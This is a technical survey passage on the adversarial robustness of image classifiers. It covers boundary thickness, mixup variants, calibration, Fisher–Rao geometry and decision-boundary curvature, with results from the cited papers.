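Across several ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet, mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, followed the same order. The thickness order also held on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and for a wide range of α and β.

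Rescaling the logits doesn't change a classifier's decisions, so it can't explain the differences in accuracy on corrupted images. But confidence could explain much of the difference in thickness. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and mixup's blended labels discourage extreme probabilities. Boundaries also got thinner each time the learning rate dropped during training, as we would expect if the logits were growing as the loss fell. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of a change in the boundary's position.

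To study what attacks on these networks contain, Yang and colleagues also attacked training images towards random wrong classes, relabelled each image with its wrong class, and trained a second network on the result. Earlier work had shown that such a network still does surprisingly well on clean, correctly labelled test images, because the perturbations carry patterns that are predictive but easy to disturb. The second network did worse when the attacked network had a thicker boundary. The attacked networks' clean accuracy doesn't explain this, since attacks on the network without weight decay carried the most usable patterns, although its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 93.8% for the mixup network.

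### Five regularizers under adversarial training

Yang and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ radius of 8/255. Starting from a standard recipe, they varied the initial learning rate, weight decay, an l1 penalty on the weights, early stopping, and cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image, one at a time. They kept only settings that reached more than 90% accuracy on clean training images, and they doubled the size of the attack used to measure thickness from 1.0 to 2.0.

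All five techniques thickened the boundary. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller robust generalization gap. Both trends held with a shorter training schedule and when the measurement used smaller attacks. They may be specific to this kind of training. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reported that thickness correlated strongly with the gap among networks with standard adversarial training, but hardly at all across all 1,344 of its models.

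Yang and colleagues also compared thickness with margins on the same networks. Thickness separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but the average margin did not. The minimum margin was even less useful, because every network had some images almost on the boundary.

In this experiment, thickness did better than an approximate margin, the l2 distance to the boundary along an attack. This is a weaker result than doing better than the adversarial distance, which must exceed the attack radius for an input to count towards robust accuracy. The robust accuracy, by contrast, came from l∞ attacks on test images. An overfitted network can keep its training images well away from the boundary while its test images lie close to it, so a margin measured on training images may miss the difference.

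In practice, the approximate margin is the thickness with β = 1, so the two measures differ only in whether β is 1 or 0.75. Yang and colleagues found that the results changed suddenly as β approached 1. The linear formula suggests that this happens because the logit difference at the upper level grows without limit as β approaches 1. The difference is 1.95 for β = 0.75, 2.94 for β = 0.9 and 7.6 for β = 0.999. With β = 0.75 the measure includes only the slope next to the boundary, while with β = 1 it also includes the whole plateau on which the network is almost certain.

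### What the mixup theorem proves

Yang and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, fitting mixup's blended data perfectly maximizes a classifier's worst-case thickness on the segments between examples of different classes. A perfect fit means that the classifier's probabilities match the blended label at every point between every pair of training examples. The worst case is over all α and β that are a fixed distance 1/c apart, for a whole number c greater than 1.

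The proof is a counting argument. For c = 2, the range of g, from −1 to 1, is divided into four bands of width 0.5. The four bands split the segment's length, so the thinnest can have at most a quarter of it. A perfect mixup classifier reaches this maximum because its g changes at a constant rate along the segment, which gives each band exactly a quarter.

The assumption of zero mixup loss is strong, and Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a classifier with a loss close to zero has nearly the best thickness. The solution also isn't unique, since a classifier whose output swings back and forth at a constant rate has the same thickness but is less robust.

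The theorem also concerns a different quantity from the one measured in the experiments. With the levels fixed at 0 and 0.75, a perfect mixup classifier has g between them on 37.5% of each segment. Another classifier's g could drop quickly to 0.5, stay there for most of the segment and fall at the end, which would make its boundary much thicker. The theorem also covers segments between training examples, while the experiments mostly use segments from examples to their adversarial versions.

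### Noisy mixup

Yang and colleagues designed noisy mixup to thicken the boundary between clean images and everything else. With probability 0.5, it replaces one of the two images in a blend with random noise, which has its own class, "NONE". A reviewer suspected that the extra class alone might account for the benefit, so Yang and colleagues tested a version that includes the noise class but never blends noise with real images. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The transferred attacks come from a ResNet-110 and use a radius of 8/255.

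| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Transferred attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Mixup with separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary and improved every kind of robustness in the table. The reviewer's objection had some merit for corrupted images, where the extra class alone gave 3.6 of the 5.1 percentage points gained. Against PGD, it gave only 2.4 of the 9.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains were smaller and clean accuracy fell more, from 78.3% to 72.2%. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 1.5%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 51.3% to 52.5%.

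The most informative result is the 11.7% accuracy under PGD, which has full access to the network in this test. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues reached 46% at the same radius, with a different architecture. The much higher accuracy under transferred attacks shows that perturbations designed for another network often fail on this one, even though effective ones exist nearby.

Earlier work on mixup had found the same pattern. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method, reports that it helped against transferred attacks, but that neither mixup nor ordinary networks withstood iterative attacks with full access to the network. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which also blends activations in hidden layers, improved accuracy against a one-step attack but not significantly against PGD. Its explanation is that blending covers only the directions between examples, while an attacker can use any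 direction. Noisy mixup also covers the directions from images towards random noise, but most of the space around each image remains uncovered.

Even the 11.7% may be too high, because it comes from only 20 attack steps. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tested a combination of mixup and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 42.6% after 10 attack steps to 38.5% after 1,000.

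As a training target, thickness looks better suited to corrupted images than to attacks. Later methods in this line have also moved toward handling corruptions. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) added noise to blends of both inputs and hidden features, and reported better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to several kinds of perturbation. *NoisyMix* (2022) extended this method specifically for common corruptions, and its theory relies on smoother boundaries and a larger margin instead of thickness.

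One reviewer remained unconvinced that thickness causes robustness and wanted to see a method that makes networks more robust by directly increasing thickness. Dividing the logits by a constant directly increases thickness, at least for confident networks, but adds no robustness. Any benefit must come from how training changes the position of the boundary.

### Dependence on calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. The usual way to calibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number τ chosen on held-out data. This doesn't change the network's decisions, but in the linear case it multiplies the boundary thickness by τ, up to the distance to the boundary. An overconfident network can therefore have a thinner boundary than an equally robust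 network that is well calibrated.

Calibrating all networks before comparing them would remove the arbitrary scale, but it would tie thickness to clean accuracy. A calibrated network that makes more mistakes must be less confident on average, which would tend to make its boundary look thicker.

Poor calibration can also interfere with the attacks we use to check the measure. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) showed that poor calibration in language models can hide the gradients that attacks rely on, making the models appear more robust than they are. An attacker can undo this effect by adjusting the temperature.

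Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at various temperatures but tested and attacked all of them at τ = 1. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, raising the training temperature from 1 to 50 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 93.0%. Most of this apparent gain was a failure of the attack, since accuracy under the C&W attack rose only from 19.2% to 36.1% and the network remained vulnerable to targeted attacks.

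Thickness could easily lead to the opposite conclusion about such a network. To reach the same confidence during training at τ = 50, the network needs logits fifty times as large. At τ = 1 those logits make it extremely overconfident, so its boundary would look very thin. Measuring thickness involves targeted attacks, so it should suffer less from this failure than untargeted PGD does, but a comparison between the two could still be badly wrong.

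### Dependence on the attack

No segment can be longer than the attack that produced it, so the size of the attack limits thickness. As a result, an input farther from the boundary can contribute less than a nearer one. For the linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 and an attack of size 1, an input 1.5 units from the boundary moves to 0.5, stays between the two levels throughout, and contributes 1. An input 3 units away only reaches 2, where g is still 0.76, so it contributes nothing.

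Yang and colleagues found the same trends with several attack sizes, so this probably does not explain their results. It matters more for very robust networks, where more attacks would stop short.

Using one attack per input also leaves out most of the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds many other perpendicular directions in which the boundary is only slightly farther away than at its nearest point, and a single segment can't show how many there are. *RDI* (2025) points out a more practical drawback, which is that thickness and most other boundary measures still require generating adversarial examples. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) also uses attacks, but it estimates the extent of the boundary itself, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled.

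## Fisher–Rao distance and the geometry of output probabilities

Boundary thickness uses probabilities, while path length and image size usually use logits. The choice matters because logits can change a lot while the probabilities barely change. In a network with two classes, let u be the first logit minus the second. As u rises from 0 to 1, the probability of the first class goes from 50% to 73%. As u rises from 6 to 7, it only goes from 99.75% to 99.91%. The Fisher information metric measures distance between probabilities and gives the second change much less weight than the first.

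### The metric on probabilities

If the probability of each class k changes from p_k by a small amount dp_k, the squared Fisher length of the change is

ds² = Σ (dp_k)² / p_k.

With two classes this becomes dp²/(p(1 − p)), as Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) derive in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*. A change of one percentage point therefore has a greater Fisher length near certainty than near 50%. The same change in the logit u has a smaller Fisher length near certainty, because p changes less with u there. A small change du has Fisher length √(p(1 − p))·du, which is 0.5 du at p = 0.5, about 0.1 du at p = 0.99 and about 0.03 du at p = 0.999.

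For small changes, half the squared Fisher length is about equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), a standard measure of how much a distribution q differs from p. Going from 50% to 60%, for example, gives 0.0203 for half the squared length and 0.0204 for the KL divergence. But the KL divergence has no upper limit, and it isn't a distance because swapping p and q usually changes it.

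The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, give it in closed form:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p_k q_k) ).

The square roots of a classifier's output probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the Fisher–Rao distance between two outputs is twice the angle between their points. The coordinates are never negative, so the angle is at most 90 degrees and the distance is at most π.

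### Pulling the metric back to the input

To measure an input perturbation in the same way, we need to know how it changes the probabilities. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, and let F be the matrix with p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k elsewhere. Then

G = JᵀFJ

is the pullback of the Fisher metric, and a small perturbation δ has squared length δᵀGδ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, describe G as a variance. Each logit changes by some amount under δ, and δᵀGδ is the variance of these amounts when each class has its probability as its weight. Adding the same function to every logit therefore changes the Lipschitz constant but not G.

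The Fisher length of an input path x(t) is

∫₀¹ √( x′(t)ᵀ G(x(t)) x′(t) ) dt,

which is the Euclidean path length with G in place of JᵀJ. The Fisher–Rao margin of an input is the smallest Fisher length of any path from it to a change of decision.

### The margin with two classes

For two classes, the Fisher–Rao distance between probabilities p and q is 2|arcsin √p − arcsin √q|. The table gives the distance from each probability to 0.5, where the two classes tie.

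| Probability of the top class | Logit margin | Fisher–Rao distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.37 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.51 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 1.57 |

Raising the confidence above 0.99 adds little to the Fisher–Rao distance. At that confidence, multiplying the logits by ten raises the logit margin from 4.60 to 46, but raises the distance only from 1.37 to 1.57. For a less confident input with a logit margin of 1, the same rescaling more than triples the distance, from 0.48 to 1.56. So the measure still depends on the scale of the logits, and large logits bring the distance for every input close to the same upper limit.

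A more basic problem is that this margin contains almost no information about the input space. Every path from p to 0.5 is at least as long as the Fisher length in the table, and a path along which p never rises has exactly that length. If such a path exists, the margin depends only on the network's confidence. Two images with a confidence of 0.99 then both have a margin of 1.37, even if one is a hundred times closer to the boundary in input space. With more classes, the margin can be larger than the direct distance to a tie, because the network may not be able to produce the probabilities along the direct route.

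To get a bound on the adversarial distance, we have to divide by a rate of change. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of G, so that √λ is the greatest Fisher length per unit of input. Within a ball around x, no perturbation shorter than

(Fisher–Rao distance to the nearest tie) / (largest √λ in the ball)

can change the decision. This is the usual ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, in Fisher units.

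Whether the Fisher certificate improves on the usual ratio depends on where the network is steep. For a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 and an input 3 units from the boundary, the logit certificate is 3. The Fisher certificate is 1.13/0.5 = 2.26, and it never exceeds 3.14, however far the input is from the boundary. But suppose u starts at 20, falls to 10 at slope 100, and then falls at slope 1, so that the boundary is 10.1 units away. The Lipschitz certificate is then 0.2 and the Fisher certificate is about 2.3, because the steep drop happens where the probabilities barely change. Like a local Lipschitz constant, the Fisher certificate requires a maximum over the whole ball, which is hard to compute.

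### How saturation hides a nearby boundary

Most researchers avoid this maximum and compute λ only at x. Zhang and colleagues propose its average over a dataset as a measure of robustness. G is a very large matrix, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of a K × K matrix, so λ is practical to compute. They relate it to the Jacobian by a bound that should read

λ ≤ 2 · max_k p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J‖₂².

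(Their theorem omits the factor of 2, although their bound for softmax includes it.) They show that when the top logit leads by a large amount g, λ is roughly e⁻ᵍ‖∇g‖², so it shrinks exponentially as g grows.

This makes λ very sensitive to the scale of the logits. For the linear classifier above, λ is 0.045 at the input 3 units from the boundary. Multiplying w by ten reduces λ to about 10⁻¹¹, even though the boundary is still 3 units away. A tiny λ may therefore mean only that the network is extremely confident at x.

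Zhang and colleagues compared four networks on CIFAR-10, using the average of λ and the average of 1/λ. A lower average λ and a higher average 1/λ should mean more robustness. The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks.

| Network | Mean λ | Mean 1/λ | C&W attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
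| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The two averages rank ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 in opposite orders of robustness. ResNet18 is more robust under both attacks and by the mean of 1/λ. But a few saturated images with λ close to zero can dominate that mean, which may explain the huge value for VGG16. Four networks are also too few to establish a correlation. In a timing test with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, computing λ took about three times as long as running PGD.

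### Directions of zero length

The rank of G is at most the number of classes minus one, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, at most nine independent directions have positive length under G. A small step in any of the other directions, of which at least 3,063 are independent, doesn't change the probabilities to first order.

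This holds only locally. If a score is flat at x but drops steeply a short distance away, every direction at x has zero Fisher length. A path can also go far in pixel space along directions of zero length without getting longer under G, so the shortest path under G may end at an image that looks nothing like x.

Tron and colleagues consider an exact search for that path computationally infeasible because it would have to solve a differential equation with conditions at both ends for every candidate. They instead approximate the path with two straight steps. The first follows the eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and the second follows the corresponding eigenvector at the new point.

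They tested this on a small network trained on XOR, a task in which diagonally opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. Two steps fooled the network at more points in the square than a single step of the same total size, but the gain over the whole square was at most about half a percentage point. Near the centre, where the best direction turns most sharply, it reached almost one percentage point. Two steps also did better on MNIST, most clearly for medium-sized perturbations.

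### Attacks and training methods

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) proposed the single-step version in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Its smallest successful perturbation had a mean l2 size of 1.80 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for a single step along the gradient of the loss. The corresponding sizes were 1.06 and 1.11 on CIFAR-10, and 0.47 and 0.48 on ImageNet. We should expect small differences because the eigenvector and the gradient point along the same line when there are two classes, and nearly do whenever one rival class has almost all the remaining probability.

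Zhao and colleagues also plotted λ against the smallest successful perturbation for 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbation size fell roughly linearly as log λ rose. This is evidence that λ helps rank images by robustness within one network, where the scale of the logits is fixed.

They then trained a detector on the 20 largest eigenvalues. For one-step gradient attacks, the chance that it ranked a random adversarial image above a random normal one was 0.96 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-10. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) reports 0.92 to 0.94 on MNIST, using Fisher information about the weights instead of the input. Part of the signal may be low confidence, which raises λ. Zhao and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and they note that such attacks had defeated earlier detectors.

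TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, penalizes the KL divergence between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. Picot and colleagues replaced this penalty with the squared Fisher–Rao distance. They tested both versions with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at an l∞ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the replacement raised robust accuracy from 50.5% to 51.5%, barely changed clean accuracy, and cut training time by a fifth. But in a second comparison with different settings, TRADES reached 52.1% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy about one percentage point lower than the Fisher–Rao version's. The gain in robust accuracy from the Fisher–Rao distance is therefore no larger than the effect of tuning.

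*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from training on perturbations along the top eigenvector. The paper compares this method with PGD, TRADES and a hybrid that uses several gradient steps to raise both the loss and the KL divergence. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 0.5.

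| Training | Robust accuracy | Median λ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| Hybrid | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| Eigenvector | 70.47% | 0.029 |

Eigenvector training gave the highest accuracy and the lowest λ, but the other results don't support λ as a measure of robustness. The TRADES network was more robust than the PGD network despite having twice the median λ. The hybrid network had four times the median λ of the eigenvector network and almost the same robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, hybrid training did slightly better on all three networks tested. Wei and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector is harder to estimate with so many classes.

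### The influence measure

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to compare perturbations that have different units, such as changes to pixels and changes to weights. Their influence measure is the largest possible value of

(change in f)² / (Fisher length)²

over all directions of a small perturbation, where f is usually the cross-entropy loss. It equals ∇f G⁺ ∇fᵀ, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which ignores the directions of zero length. Shu and Zhu prove that the result is the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Writing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the norm of the Jacobian by 255 but doesn't affect the influence measure.

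They computed the influence measure for a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 test images. Its 95th percentile was 0.678 for the ResNet50 and 0.352 for the DenseNet121, so they preferred the DenseNet121, which was also more accurate. They also added 3,000 images of overlapping digits to MNIST. At the same recall, the influence measure detected these images with higher precision than the Jacobian norm.

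The invariance has a serious cost for robustness. A measure that stays the same when we stretch the input space can't tell us how far away anything in that space is. If the perturbation can change the whole image, f is the cross-entropy and G has its full rank of K − 1, the formula reduces to

(1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability of the class used in the loss. The two percentiles above then correspond to confidences of about 60% and 74%. This also explains why the measure is good at finding ambiguous digits.

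Shu and Zhu also computed an influence score for each pixel, and changed the predictions for two selected images by altering the pixel with the highest score. But with two classes, every pixel that has any effect gets the same score, (1 − p)/p, however weak the effect is. With more classes, the score depends on which probabilities the pixel changes, but still not on how strongly it changes them.

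### Comparing classes

De and Säfken (2025), in *The Myth of Robust Classes*, used Fisher–Rao margins to ask whether some classes are more robust than others. They took a single pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier and moved images towards each of the other classes, using G to choose the direction of each step. Across 3,659 paths on which the prediction changed, the mean distance ranged from 41.76 for cats to 162.68 for airplanes. Animals generally had shorter distances than vehicles, though frogs had a longer mean distance (111.67) than automobiles (98.34).

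These numbers are sums of predicted changes in the logit difference, not Fisher lengths. The algorithm takes steps of Fisher length 1 and adds the change predicted at each step. De and Säfken say that with infinitely small steps and exact calculations, the total would equal the actual change in the logit difference, which is the logit margin for that target. But a step of length 1 is large, since with two classes the distance to a tie is at most 1.57. The update as printed also increases the difference it should reduce, which may be a misprint.

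They also found that many paths ended in a class other than the target, which they call shielding. It was most common for trucks (92%) and ships (88%). They hypothesize that a class can seem robust because the network assigns it a large volume of input space, even if the network hasn't learned the class's boundary well. Results from one classifier aren't enough to settle this.

### Do networks magnify areas near boundaries?

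G tends to be large near a decision boundary because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) shows this pattern in a classifier's internal representation, where the Fisher metric is large along the boundaries and small within each class. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues note in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023) that this is in some sense necessarily true for correctly classified points.

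They therefore studied hidden layers, where softmax plays no part, and measured how much a layer's activations magnify a small region of input space, using Euclidean distance between activations. In very wide networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the magnification depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it is unrelated to the classes, but training changes this. In a network trained on MNIST, the magnification along a line between an image of a 7 and an image of a 6 grew near the middle, roughly where the decision changes, and stayed fairly small at the two images.

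A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. Magnification was greatest where several boundaries met, and the contrast was stronger in later layers. It was also high near incorrect boundaries, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class. In networks trained without labels, the pattern was clear with the Barlow Twins method but not with SimCLR.

These measurements cover only lines and planes through a few images, and most of the images along them are unrealistic blends. The measurements also don't establish whether magnification is good or bad for robustness, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave the question open. Stretching the space around a boundary can help a network separate similar images of different classes, but they point out that it could also make the network too sensitive to small changes in the input.

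## Curvature and extent of the decision boundary

Other measures describe how sharply the decision boundary bends or how large it is. Unlike boundary thickness, these properties don't change when we rescale the logits. But neither includes the distance from an input to the boundary, which determines whether an attack can succeed.

### How curvature shortens the adversarial distance

Suppose a two-class network gives an input a score of m, and the decision changes when the score falls to 0. In the direction that lowers the score fastest, a perturbation of size e lowers it by about

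g·e + ½·v·e²,

where g is the slope at the input and v is the curvature, the rate at which the slope gets steeper. The fall reaches m at

e = (g/v) · (√(1 + 2vm/g²) − 1).

The table gives this distance for four inputs that all have a margin of 1 and a slope of 1.

| Curvature v | Adversarial distance | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 9 |

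Dividing the margin by the slope at the input gives 1 in every row, which is twice the true distance when v = 4 and five times the true distance when v = 40.

If v is an upper limit on the curvature in every direction throughout a ball around the input, the formula gives a certificate within that ball. This certificate can be better than a Lipschitz one. When v = 4, the slope at distance r can reach 1 + 4r, so a local Lipschitz constant can certify at most the radius that solves r = 1/(1 + 4r), which is about 0.39. The curvature formula certifies the full 0.5 because it accounts for the smaller slope near the input. The formula doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, whose slope changes only in jumps at the kinks.

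The quantity v measures the curvature of the score, not of the boundary. If the score depends only on the first coordinate of the input, the boundary is flat in every row of the table, and a larger v brings it closer to the input without bending it.

### Boundaries are flat in most directions

To measure how the boundary bends, let F be the logit of a rival class minus that of the correct class, and let z be a point where F = 0. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at z, the boundary's curvature along a tangent direction t of length 1 is

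κ = tᵀHt / ‖∇F(z)‖.

Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of κ by the same factor, so κ doesn't change. A sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R. By convention, κ is positive where the boundary bends around the input and negative where it bends away. With d input coordinates, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, measured along perpendicular directions that include those of greatest and least curvature.

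Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, computed these curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The large majority were close to zero, and the few that were clearly positive or negative tended to be negative. An earlier version, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), contains the same main findings. These findings are compatible with the theory in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) that a boundary can become exponentially more curved with depth, because that theory concerns only the most curved direction.

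Fawzi and colleagues then collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best summarized them. The boundary near other images was also much more curved along the leading directions than along random ones. Noise within the space spanned by these directions changed far more predictions than equally large noise outside it. The table shows what fraction of a vector's length lies in this space.

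| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These results link curvature to sensitivity, but they don't show that a bend in the boundary makes a particular image vulnerable. The shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, while the principal directions at that point run along the boundary. The overlap in the table must therefore come from directions that are curved near other images. A simple explanation is that the network's output doesn't change along most input directions, so it has neither slope nor curvature along them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that curved boundaries aren't necessarily easier to attack than flat ones, since the difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary and not on its shape.

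Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether each class occupies one connected region or many separate ones. They took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet network assigned to the same class and looked for a path between them that stayed in that class's region. They seem to have found one every time, even when one end was random noise perturbed into the class. The paths were on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line. They checked closely spaced points along each path, which doesn't prove that the whole path stays in the region. The regions are not convex. A random blend of two images from a region stayed inside it only about 80% of the time, and blends of more images stayed inside less often.

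### Perturbations that work on many images

A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters the prediction for most images. Shared curvature can explain why such perturbations exist. Suppose an input is 1 unit from the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving the input parallel to it never crosses it, but if the boundary is a circle of radius 2 that encloses the input, the same movement crosses it after 1.73 units. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes the same argument, in which a circular arc limits the distance to the boundary along a direction that many images share. A universal perturbation then follows, and higher curvature makes it smaller.

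Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a theorem. They scale distances so that every image has an adversarial distance of 1. They also assume that, near almost every image, the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ along most directions in some shared m-dimensional space. Then a perturbation of length at most

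√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the prediction for all but a share δ of the images, plus a small allowance for the exceptional directions. With κ = 0.5, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the length is about 2.1. Random noise would need a length of roughly √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The proof uses a random vector from the shared space, so it also provides a method of attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the space for LeNet from 100 CIFAR-10 images. Random vectors from this space changed the predictions for nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier on most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Its perturbations also pointed along directions of strong positive curvature, although the algorithm does not use curvature.

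Their theorem for flat boundaries assumes instead that the directions from images to their nearest boundary points lie close to a low-dimensional space. Random vectors from that space fooled fewer images. Curvature therefore adds to the explanation of universal perturbations, even though it doesn't determine the adversarial distance of any single image. The result is also consistent with the bias towards negative curvature, because it requires only a few shared directions with positive curvature.

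### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. In cross-sections through the input space, the network's decision boundary became flatter and moved further from the images. The curvature of the loss also fell sharply.

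Reducing the curvature narrowed the gap between one-step and many-step attacks. At an l∞ radius of 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under a one-step attack but only 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. When the loss is strongly curved, the gradient at the image poorly predicts the worst perturbation, so an attack needs more steps to correct its direction. A large gap in accuracy between one-step and many-step attacks therefore suggests strong curvature, and measuring the gap takes little computation.

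More recent measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* support the flattening. The paper first checked its curvature formula on simple surfaces, because it had found errors in earlier estimates. It then measured the boundary near 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point. Adversarial training brought the curvatures closer to zero, especially in the directions where the boundary was nearest. Training method affected curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

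Some of this flattening follows from the greater distance alone. At the boundary point nearest to an input, the curvature can't exceed 1 divided by the distance, because a more sharply curved boundary would come closer to the input somewhere else. Finlay and colleagues found median distances of 0.09 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.52 for their most robust one, which limit the curvature to about 11 and 1.9. This limit partly accounts for a correlation between robustness and low positive curvature. Negative curvature has no such limit, and the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to be negatively curved on average, so distance can't explain all of the flattening.

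### Penalizing curvature

To find out whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized it directly. Their theory is the second-order model with the loss in place of the score. For two classes, let c be the increase in loss needed for a mistake, g the gradient of the loss, and v the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, H. If the quadratic approximation is exact, the adversarial distance is at least

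(‖g‖/v) · (√(1 + 2vc/‖g‖²) − 1).

Replacing ‖g‖ with the length of g's component along the most curved direction gives an upper bound. If c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1, v = 4 and that component has length 0.5, the distance is between 0.50 and 0.59. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along the most curved direction. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

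H has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, so they don't compute it. The change in the gradient over a small step of length h in direction z is approximately h·Hz, and their method, CURE, penalizes the square of this change:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

They choose z from the signs of the gradient, since the loss tends to curve strongly in that direction. The penalty takes two backward passes through the network, compared with around ten for a strong attack during adversarial training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at an l∞ radius of 8/255.

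| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the WideResNet against stronger attacks. Its accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD, almost the same as with 20 steps, and 44.5% under SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients. If CURE had merely hidden the gradients from PGD, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did, but it lowered it less. On the house-number dataset SVHN, a ResNet-18 with CURE had 28.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

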